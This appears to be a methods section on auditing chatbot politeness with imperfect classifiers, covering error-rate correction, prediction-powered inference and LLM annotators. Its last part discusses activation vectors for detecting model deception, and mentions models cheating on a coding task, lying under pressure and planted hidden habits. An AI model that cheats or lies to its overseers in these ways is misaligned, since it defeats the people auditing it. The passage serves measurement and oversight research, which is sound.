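Suppose 5% of each version's replies are impolite and the measure has a sensitivity of 60% on both. Its specificity is 95% on the old version and 90% on the new one, perhaps because the new version uses more words that look rude out of context. These are the results for 10,000 replies from each version.

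| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Impolite replies | 500 | 500 |
| Impolite replies flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Other replies flagged | 475 | 950 |
| Share of all replies flagged | 7.75% | 12.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 24% |

The share of replies flagged rises by more than half, although the two versions are equally polite. Most flags are wrong even on the old version, because only one reply in 20 is impolite, and a small error rate on the rest produces many false flags.

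If the auditor knows the error rates, the true share follows from simple algebra. Let p be the flagged share, π the true share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from both groups of replies, so

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the old version this is (0.0775 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.05, and for the new version it is (0.125 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.05, so the correction gives the right answer for both.

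The auditor must measure the error rates on each version. Using the old version's specificity for the new one would give (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 13.6%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 12.5%.

A measure can therefore estimate a rate well even if it classifies single replies badly. This measure's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.47 on the old version. Birkenmaier notes that researchers typically consider a value below 0.5 poor, but that such cut-offs depend on the context. A low F1 is a good reason not to discipline anyone over a single flagged reply, but it doesn't rule out a corrected comparison of two rates.

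The formula is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated specificity when the construct is rare. If the auditor estimates the old version's specificity at 92% instead of 95%, the corrected share falls slightly below zero, while an estimate of 98% gives a corrected share of 9.9%.

If the auditor codes 2,000 random replies to estimate the error rates, then uses those rates to correct the share from a very large number of machine scores, the corrected share has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. The share of the 2,000 replies that readers judged impolite, reported without the machine scores, has a margin of only 1.0 point. The formula is useful when reliable error rates already exist for the same version and kind of text, but otherwise there are better ways to use the coded replies.

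### Combining human labels with machine scores

Prediction-powered inference starts with the human-coded sample and uses the machine scores to reduce its random error. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

λ × (average machine score of the uncoded replies) + average of (human label − λ × machine score) over the coded replies

The human label is 1 for impolite and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much the machine scores count. If the coded sample represents the rest, the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the machine scores are badly biased, because the same bias appears in both parts of the estimate and cancels.

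Suppose the measure flags 7.75% of the old version's uncoded replies. In a random sample of 500, readers judge 30 replies impolite (6.0%) and the measure flags 42 (8.4%). The measure flags a slightly larger share of the sample than of the uncoded replies, so the sample probably also has too many impolite replies, and the 6.0% estimate should be lowered slightly. The margins below assume that the measure has scored far more replies than readers have coded.

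| λ | Calculation | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 6.0% | 6.0% | ±1.9 points |
| 1 | 7.75% + 6.0% − 8.4% | 5.35% | ±2.3 points |
| 0.37 | 6.0% + 0.37 × (7.75% − 8.4%) | 5.8% | ±1.7 points |

Giving the machine scores full weight makes the estimate less precise than not using them. The best weight λ here is the share of flagged replies that are impolite (0.39) minus the share of unflagged replies that are impolite (0.02), or about 0.37.

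Even with the best weight, using machine scores only slightly reduces the number of human labels needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the reduction is about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between machine scores and human labels. For this measure, R² is 0.20 on the old version and 0.11 on the new one, so the auditor would need about 20% and 11% fewer labels, respectively.

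An auditor would need about 2,200 coded replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in impolite replies from 5% to 7%. Using the measure would reduce this to about 1,700 if its specificity were 95% on both versions. Using a measure that correlated at 0.80 with the readers would reduce it to about 800.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found a similar limit when combining human choices between answers with a language model's. The two sets of choices were only weakly correlated, so a standard version of the method was only marginally better than its competitors. The paper's own version, which learns where the model's choices tend to match people's, did significantly better.

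Auditors can get more information from a measure by keeping its full score. For example, a count of five rude words in a reply contains more information than the fact that the reply passed a cut-off of one. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares using a language model's most likely label with using its probabilities for all the labels, and reports that the choice can materially affect how efficiently researchers use human labels.

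The auditor can also have people code a larger share of the flagged replies. A random sample of 500 would include about 39 flagged replies. Coding 110 flagged and 390 unflagged replies instead reduces the margin of error to about 1.5 points, but the auditor must weight each group by its real share of all replies. Without the weights, about 10% of replies would appear impolite, twice the true share. Design-based supervised learning, a method related to prediction-powered inference, handles samples like this, in which the auditor knows each reply's chance of selection.

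*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists differences between competing models among the quantities that these methods can estimate, so they suit an audit well. However, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions used in AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan, in which earlier answers don't influence which cases people judge next. An auditor who codes extra replies only where early results look bad needs one of the newer methods that allow for this.

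### Can a language model replace the readers?

An auditor could ask a language model to rate every reply. The ratings could replace the word list and still be checked against human labels, or they could replace the human labels. The case for replacing the word list is much stronger. GPT-4o far outperformed word lists in tests by Mousavi and colleagues, but those tests used human labels as the standard, so they can't show that human labels are unnecessary.

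*From traces to measures*, by Simons, Wong and colleagues, reports less favourable results. Language models rated how certain, important and moral the attitudes in a text were. Their ratings were consistent with each other but only partly met the researchers' criteria for validity.

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels for sentences from financial news with those of human annotators. Claude's labels matched the human labels for 92% of the sentences the annotators had agreed on, but for only 65% of those they had often disagreed on. Politeness is probably closer to the second case, since raters rarely agreed on the ordinary Stanford requests.

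The instructions and the rating scale also affect the labels a model gives. Hansen asked four models of different sizes and ages to label five short texts. When the choices were positive, neutral and negative, all four gave the same labels. On a five-point scale, two models labelled a passage from a bank's annual report negative, a third labelled it mostly negative, and the smallest labelled it neutral. An auditor should therefore use few categories, define each one, and test several wordings of the prompt on the coded replies before choosing one.

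Companies can update a hosted model without notice, so Birkenmaier and colleagues left closed systems such as ChatGPT out of their 2023 framework. An auditor can avoid such updates by using a downloaded model, or detect them by periodically rescoring the same coded replies.

#### Models that check each other

Suppose an auditor builds a centroid from polite and rude replies written by one language model, then asks another model whether the highest-scoring real replies are polite. The second model agrees with the centroid 95% of the time, but this figure involves no input from customers.

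The model that writes the examples and the model that judges them may both have learned from similar text that politeness means effusive thanks. The examples would then be effusive, the centroid would detect effusiveness, and the judge would approve. Customers who find such thanks insincere would disagree. Using models from different companies helps only if their mistakes differ. The study of 1,036 pairs of opposites used models to check each other in this way.

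Hiring people online doesn't guarantee human judgement either. Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models to complete their tasks. An auditor who pays for human labels should find out how the workers produced them.

Language-model ratings are safest when used as the machine scores in prediction-powered inference, where human labels correct the model's bias. The ratings will usually correlate better with readers' judgments than word-list scores do, so the auditor needs fewer human labels.

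### Validation without a trusted benchmark

Hansen argues that human labels are doubtful because annotators tire, learn as they go and bring their own opinions. Averaging several annotators' labels helps only if their errors tend to cancel. Hansen proposes instead to test whether a model can reconstruct a text from its label.

For a reply that the model has labelled polite, the test would work like this.

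1. The model writes 100 replies on the same subject, in the same style and at the same length, with the instruction to be polite.
2. A program calculates the average cosine between the embedding of the original reply and those of the new ones:

τ = (1/N) × [cos(**y**, **ŷ**₁) + … + cos(**y**, **ŷ**ₙ)]

3. It repeats the calculation many times with a newly generated polite reply in place of the original, which shows what τ looks like when the label is right.
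4. If the original's τ falls in the lowest 5% of these values, the label fails.

Two further checks guard against circular reasoning. The model must recover the intended label for at least 90% of the replies it generated, and replies generated for different labels must not be too similar.

The method caught some real problems. It rejected a label that wrongly described a bank's annual report as discussing investments, and the label for a sarcastic exchange on Reddit. On the five-point scale, when the model labelled "mostly negative" texts it had written itself, it chose that label only 5% to 7% of the time. This is a useful warning about the scale, and it requires no human labels.

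The margins are very thin, though. The bank's report counted as negative with a similarity of 0.623, against a threshold of about 0.620. Texts written to be neutral had an average similarity of 0.596 with those written to be negative. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the texts' shared subject, so sentiment changes it little.

Hansen acknowledges that errors can go undetected if the labelling and the writing are wrong in matching ways, but considers this highly unlikely. It seems quite likely for politeness, because a model that mistakes effusiveness for politeness will label an effusive, condescending reply as polite and then write more effusive replies. These will pass every check, since they will resemble the original, the model will recover its own label from them, and they will differ from the rude replies.

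The results on financial news leave the same doubt. When the model labeled a text "positive" and people labeled it "neutral", the model's label passed the test about half the time. Hansen reads some of these as cases where the model detected something that people missed, which is plausible for news that could move a share price. But the test shows only that the model is consistent, so a consistent mistake would also pass. The method also needs a model that will write the texts, and some models may refuse to write insulting ones.

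For the chatbot, a failed test is a good reason to revise the prompt or the categories before paying human coders. Readers are still needed if the test passes, because the audit's claim is about what they think.

### Criteria for internal measures

A measure built from activations can be checked against an ordinary criterion if the claim is about text. In *LLM-Measure*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024) built concept vectors from a language model's activations and used them to score documents. They report high validity in three replications of earlier social science studies. An auditor who scores documents with a politeness vector can compare the scores with readers' ratings and apply every method above.

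Claims about the model's state need a different criterion because nobody can label the state directly. Several criteria could be used, and each supports a narrower claim.

| Criterion | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the researcher controls | The dose in the Tylenol message | The vector may track danger in the text rather than fear |
| Later behaviour | Whether the model cheats on the coding task | Other conditions can cause the same behaviour |
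| The effect of steering | More cheating after adding the "desperate" vector | The vector may contain urgency as well |
| A planted condition | A hidden habit added by training | Natural cases may look different inside the model |
| Knowledge shown elsewhere | The model denies knowing an answer that it gave when under no pressure | It covers only lies about things the model has revealed |

These criteria are most convincing together because their weaknesses differ. For example, a vector for deception might separate identically worded true and false denials, predict which answers the model will later contradict, and detect a planted lie that was not used to build it. A single alternative explanation would then have to account for all three results. The auditor should choose the vector, layer and cut-off before running any of these tests.

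Most of the validity checks also work without labels for the state. The auditor can rebuild the vector from separate halves of the examples to test its stability, and check whether it predicts outcomes it shouldn't. A deception vector that also predicts the length of an honest answer is probably measuring something other than deception.

The formula for correcting a rate is harder to use because the measure's sensitivity to natural cases is unknown. An auditor can estimate it from planted lies, but the estimate may be far too high. The false-alarm rate (1 − Sp) is easier to estimate, because the auditor can collect answers that stay the same with and without pressure and treat them as honest.

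That is enough for a minimum. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the true share must be at least

(p − f) / (1 − f)

where f is the false-alarm rate. If the vector flags 3% of a chatbot's answers and 1% of the honest ones, at least 2% of the answers are deceptive, apart from sampling error. The maximum depends on what the vector misses. If it detected only 20% of deceptive answers, the true share would be 0.02/0.19, or about 10.5%.

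Even the minimum is valid only if the honest answers are typical. If the vector flags 3% of ordinary honest answers, for instance because they are longer or mention more failures, the same 3% flag rate would be consistent with no deception.
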